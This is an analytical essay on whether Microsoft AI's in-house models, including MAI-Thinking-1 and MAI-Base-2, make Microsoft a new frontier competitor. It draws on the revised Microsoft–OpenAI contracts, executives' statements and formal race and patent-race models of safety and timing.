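# Whether Microsoft building its own frontier models adds another racer to the AI frontier

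## Microsoft's model program and the question it raises

Microsoft AI (MAI) is the division that builds Microsoft's own artificial intelligence models. Microsoft set it up in March 2024, when the company's most capable AI came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The division now trains large models from scratch, and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, wants them to match the best in the world. One reading is that the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has gained another competitor and will speed up. Another is that a very large buyer of AI models has started making its own.

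### From customer to developer

By April 2025 Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, according to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*. OpenAI's models ran inside Bing, Windows and the Copilot assistant, and the new division's first job was to improve products like these. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2024), told employees that the company's AI would continue to build on the OpenAI partnership. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the laboratory Google bought in 2014, and later the startup Inflection. Most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft with him, Bass (2024) reported in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*.

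In August 2025 the division began public tests of MAI-1-preview. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025) presented it as the division's first foundation model, or large general-purpose model, trained end to end. Two months later Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract, lifting a bar on Microsoft pursuing human-level AI itself. In November Suleyman formed the MAI Superintelligence Team, where "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human performance.

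The stated ambition then grew quickly. In February 2026 Suleyman told the Financial Times that Microsoft wanted "true self-sufficiency" (OODA Loop, *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*). On 2 June, in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), he announced seven in-house models, including MAI-Thinking-1, the division's first reasoning model. Microsoft AI announced a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. Seven more models followed on 17 November, which Microsoft AI promoted largely on price in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

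"Self-sufficiency" is a difficult goal to base an argument on because it describes how much Microsoft depends on its suppliers. A company can stop depending on a supplier while its models remain a year behind the supplier's.

### How developers build a large model

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. It advances, so a developer whose models don't improve falls behind. A developer's lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and the developer matching it.

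Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. It produces a base model, which can continue a document but needs further training to reason at length, follow instructions or act as an agent that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* explains that for MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft pretrained a base model and then fine-tuned separate copies of it into specialists. MAI-Base-2 is a base model, as its name indicates, so October's news was that Microsoft had finished a pretraining run, with most of the work of turning the model into a product still ahead.

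Both models are mixtures of experts. Each contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component that picks a few of them to process each token (a word or a piece of one). In MAI-Thinking-1, it picks 8 out of 512, according to the engineering notes in *MAI-1*. These models therefore have two sizes. Total parameters are all the adjustable numbers the model stores, about 1 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1. Active parameters are the ones used to process one token, which for MAI-Thinking-1 is 35 billion, or 3.5 percent of the total. The active figure largely determines what the model costs to run.

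The number of active parameters also affects how much compute training takes. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. (News reports often confuse this with FLOPS, a speed measured in operations per second.) A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. MAI-Thinking-1's base model has 35 billion active parameters, and *MAI-1* reports 30 trillion pretraining tokens, so by this rule pretraining took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

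Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a cheaper way to catch up. Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* credits it for the free models that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have produced. Suleyman refuses to use it. Training from scratch means Microsoft must spend money relearning what other laboratories already know. But it also leaves Microsoft with the data, staff and working systems to try to pass its rivals, whereas a developer that relies on distillation needs a more advanced model to copy.

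### An added racer, or a copy

From here on, "racer" means a developer whose progress other developers must consider when they decide how fast to move. The added-racer view is that Microsoft's program intensifies competition for talent, compute and capability.

The argument that Microsoft adds another racer is that it is one of the few companies able to build frontier models. It has enormous revenues, its own data centres and its own AI chip, the Maia 200. It could also get a good model to customers immediately through Windows, Office and GitHub. Until October 2025, a contract kept it from putting much of this towards frontier models. Now the company wants models "at the absolute frontier" and gigawatt-scale compute, which means data centres that draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins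 the race for ‘superintelligence’* that from the start its Superintelligence Team included people hired away from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Rivals therefore lose researchers to Microsoft, bid against it for chips and face competition from a major customer. Even if Microsoft never leads, a rich follower a few months behind shortens the time in which the leader can charge for something nobody else offers, which naturally pushes the leader to move sooner.

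The replication view is that the program only reproduces capabilities that already exist elsewhere. Suleyman gave the best statement of it in April 2025, when it was still company strategy. Under his "off-frontier" approach, Microsoft would let others go first, wait three to six months, then build more cheaply for particular uses. He told CNBC, in an interview that NBC San Diego carried, that being first was very expensive and the duplication was unnecessary. Microsoft has since dropped the strategy, but its new contract doesn't change whether the work is duplicated. In June 2026 Suleyman told Semafor he was still measuring his models against "what was state of the art just a few months ago". In November Microsoft AI advertised MAI Code 2 as reaching 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price. Customers could already buy that quality, so the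 new model only made it cheaper. Microsoft also has access to OpenAI's own models through 2032, according to Neowin's *Microsoft aims to reduce dependency on OpenAI*, so it didn't need a copy to have the capability. If this view is right, the program moves profit from OpenAI to Microsoft without advancing the frontier.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the replication view is about what Microsoft's models can do, while the added-racer view is mostly about how other companies respond. Microsoft could spend years reproducing other people's work and still be a racer if its lag is short enough that OpenAI has to plan around it. The replication view would refute the added-racer view only if rivals also ignored the copies, or if the chips and people behind them would have gone into frontier work anyway.

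### Compared with what?

That last possibility shows why the answer depends on the baseline, the imagined alternative we compare the actual program with. Three baselines are worth distinguishing.

In the *buying baseline*, Microsoft keeps buying its best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most people seem to have this comparison in mind, and it suits the added-racer view because the program then adds a developer that would otherwise not exist. But AI laboratories spend revenue from these purchases on training, so each task Microsoft moves to its own model takes some money away from training a rival's next one. Microsoft also hasn't stopped buying, which complicates the comparison further. Laurent (2026) noted in *Microsoft MAI Models Explained* that, as of September 2026, the MAI models ran alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic in Copilot.

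In the *funding baseline*, Microsoft spends the same money on another laboratory's growth, as it did for years with OpenAI. Compared with this baseline, Microsoft's own program can shrink the largest training run without adding to total training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading laboratory has 60 units of training chips and Microsoft has 20 to commit. If Microsoft would have backed the leader, the leader would have trained on 80. With Microsoft's own program, the leader trains on 60 and Microsoft on 20, so the total is still 80 but the largest run is smaller. If Microsoft would instead have used its 20 units to run finished models for customers, as it might in the buying baseline, the program raises total training from 60 to 80. Whether the program adds training compute therefore depends on what Microsoft would otherwise have done with its chips. A developer's gain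 is displacement when it comes from chips or people another developer would have used. Displacement can still be harmful, since two companies now decide when to release where one did before, but it undercuts the claim that total effort has grown.

In the *small-model baseline*, Microsoft builds only compact, specialised models. It has already released small open models that run on PCs. In July 2026, Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) described a specialised model that matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at lower cost. If Microsoft would have built such models anyway, the savings they bring don't result from its frontier program. That leaves the large pretraining runs and the superintelligence research to explain. The boundary is blurry, though, because the June models, small and large, share data practices, infrastructure and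 evaluation methods, and a company that wanted only the small ones would still need much of this.

None of the three is clearly what would have happened otherwise. Suleyman was calling self-sufficiency "mission-critical" in April 2025, before the contract changed, so it is hard to believe Microsoft would have kept buying all its models. It would probably have done something closer to buying some and building modest ones in-house.

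### Three questions inside "joining the race"

When the Superintelligence Team launched, Goldman and Kahn wrote that Microsoft had joined the race, as did Albergotti (2025) in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. That description combines three claims that need different evidence.

Tests of Microsoft's models can show whether the company is at the frontier. Suleyman said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026) that the company aimed to reach the state of the art by 2027. By October he was claiming more, telling staff that MAI-Base-2 was stronger than the base model under GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting. Five weeks later, he made a softer claim in public, saying the two were "in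 the same ballpark" on OpenAI's own test, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*.

Nobody can say whether Microsoft makes the frontier move faster without choosing a baseline for how fast it would have moved otherwise. Microsoft's rank doesn't settle the question either. A developer can reach the frontier by the same methods and in the same month as everyone else without speeding it up, while one half a year behind can still push the leaders to move faster by undercutting their prices.

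Whether Microsoft leads other developers to take more risk is a question about their conduct, such as how long they test a model and what they release despite doubts. Speed and risk don't have to rise together. A laboratory that finds a more efficient way to train can move faster without skipping tests, while one that fears losing customers may cut its testing short without gaining any new capability. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, his founding essay for the team, Suleyman (2025) rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all tasks). He also conceded that developers work under "immense competitive pressure" and that less safe systems may be able to develop faster. He told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". These statements may be sincere, but they concern how Microsoft means to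 behave, so they are limited evidence of how its rivals will respond. A careful entrant can still lead its rivals to take more risk, though it could also make them more careful if it is willing to help set common limits.

### What would count as evidence

The added-racer view predicts that rivals will raise pay or change their terms to keep people Microsoft wants. It would be further supported if Microsoft hired researchers who were not already doing frontier work, because that would increase the total number of frontier researchers. A scientist who leaves Anthropic for Microsoft is evidence of competition for talent, but the move mostly shifts effort between labs and does little to speed up the frontier. The replication view would be supported if the new staff mainly rebuilt known methods and other labs filled the vacancies with little trouble.

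Whether Microsoft's use of compute suggests an added racer depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. It does if Microsoft builds data centres it would not have built without the program, moves chips from customer services to training, or makes a rival wait longer or pay more for its own supply. If Microsoft's training runs use machines that OpenAI would have rented for training, total training compute stays flat and the replication view is more plausible.

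The clearest evidence of whether Microsoft is adding to the frontier or replicating it is what its models can do. If Microsoft reaches a result first, or publishes a method that other developers adopt, it has done more than replicate. If every MAI release matches something that has been on sale for several months, and the lag stays about the same, replication is a good description of the models. A shrinking lag is harder to interpret, because Microsoft could be on its way to leading or just copying faster. Other companies' reactions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already racing one another, so a fast release after a Microsoft launch means little by itself. It would be much better evidence if a rival cut a price or moved up a release date and gave Microsoft as the reason.

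## What contracts and company statements show

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI dates from 2019, and until October 2025 it limited what Microsoft could build for itself. Neither company announced those limits. Journalists learned of them from people who knew the terms, so the outline is fairly reliable but some important details are missing.

### What Microsoft could not build

Before the revision, Microsoft could not develop its own AGI until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The 2019 contract, made public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*).

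That ban alone would not have stopped Microsoft from training larger and larger models, since it could have maintained that none of them was AGI. But Goldman and Kahn reported that the contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, though they gave no figure. Because frontier models take the most compute, the cap would have kept Microsoft away from the frontier in practice.

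Microsoft could also have lost the technology it was paying for. Under a clause from 2019, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access by determining that OpenAI had achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a category called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if the board judged that OpenAI's AI could earn the maximum profits owed to investors, which at the time included $92 billion for Microsoft. The AI didn't have to earn the money first, though Microsoft had to approve the method behind the judgment. So in the worst case, Microsoft would have lost OpenAI's newest models while still banned from building a replacement. This weakens comparisons between Microsoft's program and a world in which it kept buying from OpenAI, because the old contract didn't guarantee that it could.

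It is less clear how much the limits held Microsoft back. In April 2025, Suleyman presented staying behind as a choice, telling CNBC that the strategy was "to really play a very tight second", as NBC San Diego quoted him. In November, after the cap was gone, he told Fortune that it had been "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Both remarks suited Microsoft's situation at the time, and the April one is hard to take at face value because the contract ruled out the alternative.

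But chips were scarce too. Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that Microsoft had trained its first in-house text model on only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and called it very small. He testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. GeekWire reported that he called the investment in OpenAI a "one-way door" that meant diverting computing resources from Microsoft's own AI teams. If chips were the tighter limit, lifting the cap would have changed little until Microsoft also decided to use more of them for its own models.

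### The revisions of October 2025 and April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new contract on 28 October 2025. Both companies published the same summary of the changes, which says Microsoft can now pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties" (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). An accompanying restructuring left Microsoft with about 27 percent of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, so it benefits if OpenAI succeeds even though it also has a reason to compete. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

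In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a collaboration with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the October terms still stood, including Microsoft's exclusive licence. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would breach their contract. That dispute led to another renegotiation, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms, which ended the exclusivity and are the latest published.

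| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Barred until 2030 | Free, alone or with others | No published change |
| Cap on Microsoft's training compute | Yes, figure unknown | Only if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI | No published change |
| Rights to OpenAI's models and products | To 2030, or until OpenAI declared AGI | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
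| Rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Not published | Until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever is first | No published change |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | 20 percent | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, same percentage, with a total cap |

The cap on OpenAI's payments is $38 billion, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cited. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

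Many observers concluded that the April deal had also ended the AGI clause. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through seven years of announcements and bases that conclusion on a new phrase, under which OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". That reading is sensible for the payments, but the October terms also tied two other provisions to AGI. Microsoft's rights to research methods would end early if an expert panel verified AGI, and the remaining compute limits applied only until OpenAI declared it. The April announcement includes no term on either point, so both may still be in force.

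The compute limits that apply when Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) to develop AGI could constrain the company well before 2032. In October 2025 the companies described these limits as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. That left plenty of room then, but training runs grow quickly. In his June 2026 keynote, published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Suleyman predicted that the compute applied to frontier models would increase a thousandfold within a few years.

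Microsoft has a contractual reason to train from scratch, because a model that uses none of OpenAI's IP is exempt from the contract's compute limits, however large it gets. The reason Suleyman gives publicly is that customers can trust a model whose data Microsoft has licensed and can trace. Nobody at Microsoft appears to have publicly cited the compute limits as a motive, but they would help explain why a company with legal access to OpenAI's models trains its own from scratch, which otherwise looks wasteful.

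### A permission and a licence

The lifted ban is the most direct evidence that the field has gained an independent developer. Companies don't usually bargain over a ban on something that neither side expects to happen, and Microsoft had already added OpenAI to its list of competitors in July 2024. Microsoft formed the Superintelligence Team nine days after announcing the new contract. The ban would have expired in 2030, so the revision freed Microsoft at least four years earlier, which is a long time in a field that changes every few months.

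The licence is evidence for the opposite view. Microsoft could have put OpenAI's best models into Windows, Office and GitHub without ever training a large model itself. Its rights cover model architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for fine-tuning. For now they also cover research, which under the October terms includes models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Nadella told Patel that consumer hardware was the only OpenAI IP Microsoft didn't have. He described an Excel agent that Microsoft had built on a GPT model, and planned to train GPT models further where Microsoft had its own data. He said he thought of Microsoft as "having a frontier-class model" that it could build on with full flexibility.

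So the replication view is right that Microsoft's customers would have had frontier models anyway, at least until 2032. It is much weaker on whether the licence makes Microsoft's own program redundant, because having the right to use a model isn't the same as knowing how to make the next one. The Decoder, drawing on The Information, reported that in the years before the revision Suleyman's teams had trouble reproducing OpenAI's models, and that he complained for weeks that OpenAI wasn't meeting its obligations to share. OpenAI's selective sharing reportedly made it hard for the teams to understand chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. If that account is right, Microsoft had broad contractual rights but still couldn't easily do what OpenAI did.

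A licensee also doesn't choose what to train or when to release it. While Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models, a rival could find out what Microsoft might offer next year just by watching OpenAI. Now that Microsoft is building its own models, the rival has to watch both companies, however good the licensed models are.

The April amendment made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models non-exclusive, so those models no longer set Microsoft's cloud apart from Amazon's. Models of its own could, which is a good commercial reason to build them even if they can do nothing new. The published terms include no fee for the licence now that Microsoft's revenue share has ended. If there is no fee, running an OpenAI model costs Microsoft little beyond the hardware, so a model of its own saves money only if it is cheaper to run. Moving Copilot's work from OpenAI's models to MAI's would then also take little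 money from OpenAI's next training run. Microsoft does have to pay for Anthropic's models, so replacing those with its own would avoid that expense and reduce Anthropic's revenue.

Much more money flows from OpenAI to Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices combined. Microsoft is trying to match a company that is also one of its largest customers. It seems unlikely to set out to ruin OpenAI, though it may still be happy to take some of OpenAI's business.

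### How the stated aim moved

In April 2025, Suleyman told CNBC that "maybe we don't develop the absolute frontier", meaning that Microsoft didn't need to be the first to build the best model in the world. He expected the company to be "deeply partnered" with OpenAI until at least 2030. Microsoft's long-term goal was already self-sufficiency, which it planned to reach while staying a few months behind the frontier. Suleyman later used "absolute frontier" to describe what Microsoft was doing.

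Seven months later the message had changed. In an interview with Patel, Nadella promised to build a "world-class superintelligence team" and pursue the goal with "high ambition". In the same answer, he said he didn't want to spend computing power on work that was "just duplicative". He was announcing frontier work and trying to explain why it wouldn't repeat OpenAI's, although the "duplicative" remark on its own sounds like a decision to stay out of frontier training. He also mentioned that Suleyman would publish the lab's plans later that week, which places the interview just before the team's launch on 6 November, so the remark wasn't an earlier rejection of frontier work that he later reversed.

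Nadella explained that Microsoft's products would mostly use OpenAI's models, while MAI would build models that were cheaper, faster or better suited to a particular product, and do research to prepare for the breakthroughs still needed. He said MAI's first text model was meant to "prove out the core capability" and show what the team could do with more chips. One of his interviewers, the analyst Dylan Patel, asked how Microsoft would lead once its access to OpenAI's models ended in seven years. Nadella answered mostly by listing the people he had hired.

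MAI-Base-2 looks like the duplication Nadella said he wanted to avoid, because Suleyman promotes it by comparing it with an OpenAI base model that Microsoft's licence ought to cover. Nadella could reply that Microsoft can't learn to train frontier models by licensing them, and that it needs the practice before 2032. That is a reasonable defence, but in making it he would concede that the model, for now, duplicates a capability Microsoft already had.

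Suleyman was bolder than Nadella that week. He told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a culture "focused on developing the absolute frontier", though he acknowledged that the company would need several years to get fully on that path. *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI* (Çelebi, 2025) quotes him as saying that Microsoft had to "train frontier models of all scales" with its own data and computing power. He also agreed with David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that American developers should accelerate, and thought they should go "as fast as possible" within the limits of safety. Perhaps he sees no conflict between this and his founding essay's rejection of a race to AGI, but a rival trying to predict Microsoft's behaviour would probably give more weight to his support for moving fast.

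In February 2026, Suleyman told the Financial Times that Microsoft needed its own foundation models at the absolute frontier. "My personal mission at Microsoft is to build superintelligence," he added, according to a summary of the interview by Stellar Moments. A month later, Microsoft moved responsibility for the Copilot assistant from him to another executive, leaving him to concentrate on models. In a memo about the change, quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Reorgs Its AI Businesses*, Suleyman told staff that superintelligence required "frontier models, at scale", and that everything else followed from this. In his own memo, which appears in Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella promised talent and compute for models with "real product impact". He wanted better test scores, lower costs of running the company's services, advances at the frontier "when it comes to meeting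 enterprise needs", and new research breakthroughs.

A model can advance the frontier of what businesses need, such as handling spreadsheets, without being the most capable model in the world. Nadella has consistently been the more restrained of the two, and he decides how much Microsoft spends on training. So where they differ, his statements are probably the better guide to what the company will do.

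In the June 2026 keynote, Suleyman told developers that Microsoft's job was to keep them "building at the absolute frontier". That is a promise about what developers will be able to use on Microsoft's platform, which also carries other companies' models, so Microsoft could keep it without ever training the best model itself. Suleyman told Semafor that the company's goal for that period was to be the lowest-cost player on the frontier. That is a more modest goal than leading, but it could put pressure on companies that depend on charging high prices there.

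By August, Ali Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence Team. According to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, he talked about building frontier models and tuning them for particular industries, and described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission. Suleyman had described self-sufficiency similarly sixteen months earlier. Microsoft's wish to depend less on OpenAI barely changed throughout the period. It became less willing to be a few months late, though its emphasis on price still reflects some of that willingness.

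### What the regulators examined

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on deals between large cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. They warned that such deals could affect other firms' access to computing power and engineers, make it costly for a developer to switch to another cloud, and give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that its competitors could not see.

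This last concern is the one that applies when a partner becomes a competitor. A cloud company that has seen how its partner trains models could use that knowledge to build its own. If Microsoft did this, it would be replicating OpenAI's work with inside help. The evidence on whether it did is mixed. Microsoft had the rights, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI held back the most useful details, and Microsoft insists that it did not distill its new models from anyone else's.

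In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained effective control. The decision concerned only jurisdiction. The authority didn't rule on whether the partnership was good or bad for competition, or on what would happen if Microsoft became a frontier developer.

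Both bodies were looking at the old arrangement. They also have the opposite concern to people who worry about a race. A competition authority usually welcomes a partner that starts building its own models, because buyers get another supplier and prices may fall. The same competition could push OpenAI or Anthropic to release a model sooner. A regulator's approval of Microsoft's independence would therefore not be evidence that it is harmless.

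### Permission, intention and effect

Contracts are good evidence of what Microsoft is permitted to do. It is allowed to build AGI, and none of the terms published since October 2025 has removed that permission. Contracts are less reliable as a forecast, even over a few months. The February 2026 statement that Microsoft's licence was exclusive was out of date by the end of April.

Microsoft's intentions are harder to establish, because Suleyman and Nadella speak to customers, investors and potential hires. Documents they didn't write for the public deserve more weight. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to put $10 billion more into OpenAI, Nadella warned in an internal email that Microsoft could end up in IBM's old position and OpenAI in Microsoft's, GeekWire reported. He meant the early days of the personal computer, when IBM was the established company and Microsoft its much smaller partner.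 In court four years later, he said that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he had wanted it to keep building its own knowledge. Microsoft's desire for independence is therefore real and predates the Superintelligence Team and the talk of self-sufficiency. The email is much weaker evidence that Microsoft wants to lead, since it could avoid IBM's position by owning a model that is good enough without being the best.

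Contracts and company statements can't show whether Microsoft's work on its own models has affected other developers. The October contract would read the same whether OpenAI had rearranged its release schedule around Microsoft or ignored MAI completely.

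## What formal models of technology races predict

Economists and game theorists use formal models to study how competitors react to one another. They reduce a race to a few quantities, such as how able each team is and how badly it wants to win, and work out what self-interested teams would do. The main models predate Microsoft's program and give different predictions of how much an extra competitor matters, mostly because they rest on different assumptions. Some of those assumptions describe Microsoft much better than others.

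### How a race can make the winner careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

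Teams may also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The teams' choices depend on what they know about one another. Suppose they all know everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With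 a gap of 0.1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

If teams know only their own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. The strongest team still wins, and weak teams take the most risk. If teams don't know their own capability, they all choose the same safety level, µ/(en), also capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought this last case was close to the position of AI research when they were writing, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

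### What a sixth team does to the risk

When n teams' capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap between first and second is 1/(n + 1). A sixth team therefore narrows the gap from 1/6 to 1/7. If capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so the average risk of disaster rises from 5/6 to 6/7, an increase of about 2.4 percentage points. The paper's general formula for public information gives the same result, with a risk of 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is no greater than e.

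The same exercise for all three information cases, with µ = 1, gives these risks:

| What teams know | Enmity | Five teams | Six teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Only their own | 1 | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Only their own | 0.5 | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 67.2% | 71.7% |

The absolute numbers aren't forecasts. They are high because with µ = 1, a team can make up for having no ability by dropping every precaution. If ability matters more, teams gain less from cutting corners. With µ = 4, an enmity of 0.5 and public capabilities, the risk is 26.5 percent for five teams and 30.6 percent for six. The sixth team still adds about four percentage points, but in the table, halving the enmity changes the risk much more than removing a team does.

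These are averages over every possible draw, and Microsoft isn't a random draw. If five teams have known capabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and enmity is 1, the leader's gap is 0.1 and the risk is 90 percent. A sixth team at 0.5 doesn't change the risk, because the runner-up is still at 0.6. A newcomer at 0.65 becomes the runner-up, which halves the gap and raises the risk to 95 percent. A newcomer at 0.95 leads by 0.25, and the risk falls to 75 percent. So a newcomer raises the risk most when it is just behind the leader or just ahead of it, and lowers the risk when it leads by more than the previous leader did.

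By this logic, if everyone knows that Microsoft's models will trail second place, its program has no effect on the winner's precautions. In theory, this strongly supports the replication view, at least on safety, and Microsoft's models do seem to lag the leaders by some months. But the result holds only if rivals are sure that Microsoft will still be behind at the finish. If there is a 10 percent chance that it becomes a full sixth team, and everyone learns whether it has before choosing their precautions, the average risk in the example with µ and e at 1 rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

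A sixth team can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities, since only weak teams take risks in that case and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. But this happens only if ability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5, a sixth team helps only once µ exceeds about 6.5, when the risk is already below 0.4 percent, so this exception offers little comfort.

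### How much sooner a breakthrough comes

The disaster model ranks teams but leaves out time. Economists who study patent races include it because they want to know when the first firm will make an invention. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models n identical firms that each pay for research up front. A firm's spending, x, determines its rate of success, h(x), which is its chance of making the invention in any short period. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. The firms succeed independently, so their rates add up and the expected wait for the invention is 1/(n × h(x)).

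Loury found that each firm spends less as rivals multiply, because more rivals lower its chance of winning but not its costs. The invention still comes sooner, because the extra firm's spending more than makes up for the others' cuts. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption by having firms pay running costs until one of them wins. An extra rival then lowers each firm's total cost by shortening the race, and each firm spends more as rivals multiply.

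Frontier AI has both kinds of cost. A data centre is mostly an up-front commitment, while a developer that drops out can stop paying for rented chips and researchers' salaries. So the theory doesn't predict whether OpenAI would spend more or less on research because of Microsoft. Either way, it predicts that an additional, equal competitor would make the next breakthrough come sooner.

Suppose five equal firms would take 12 months on average to reach a breakthrough. The first calculations in the table hold the five firms' spending fixed. The two that let spending respond ignore interest and assume that a firm must quadruple its spending to double its rate of success.

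| Sixth firm | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Equal to the others, whose spending doesn't change | 10.0 months |
| Equal, with up-front costs (Loury) | 10.7 months |
| Equal, with running costs (Lee and Wilde) | 9.8 months |
| One tenth as productive, others unchanged | 11.8 months |
| Takes all its inputs from the others, with no gain or loss in efficiency | 12.0 months |

A sixth firm as productive as each of the other five cuts the wait for the next breakthrough by a sixth, equivalent to a 20 percent faster pace. A sixth firm that is only a tenth as productive cuts it by 2 percent, or about a week. Microsoft's spending is therefore a poor guide to how much it speeds up the frontier. If most of its work goes into relearning what other laboratories already know, it may have a large budget and still contribute very little to the next breakthrough.

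The last row shows pure displacement, in which the sixth firm takes a sixth of everyone's inputs and all six end up the same size. The result depends on how research responds to scale. If returns diminish, as in the calculations above where doubling the success rate takes four times the inputs, the wait falls to 11.0 months. If returns increase, so that doubling a firm's inputs multiplies its success rate by about 2.8, the wait rises to 13.1 months. Frontier training partly fits the second case, since a developer can't replace one enormous training run with several small ones. If Microsoft's chips would otherwise have gone into OpenAI's largest run, using them for its own models could slow the frontier down.

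Loury also found that, from society's point of view, too many firms enter such a race and they spend too much, because each ignores how its own effort lowers the others' chances of winning. This strengthens the complaint about duplicated work, although the calculation leaves out any benefit to society beyond the winner's prize. In some other models, such as the one in Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, the number of firms makes no difference to R&D.

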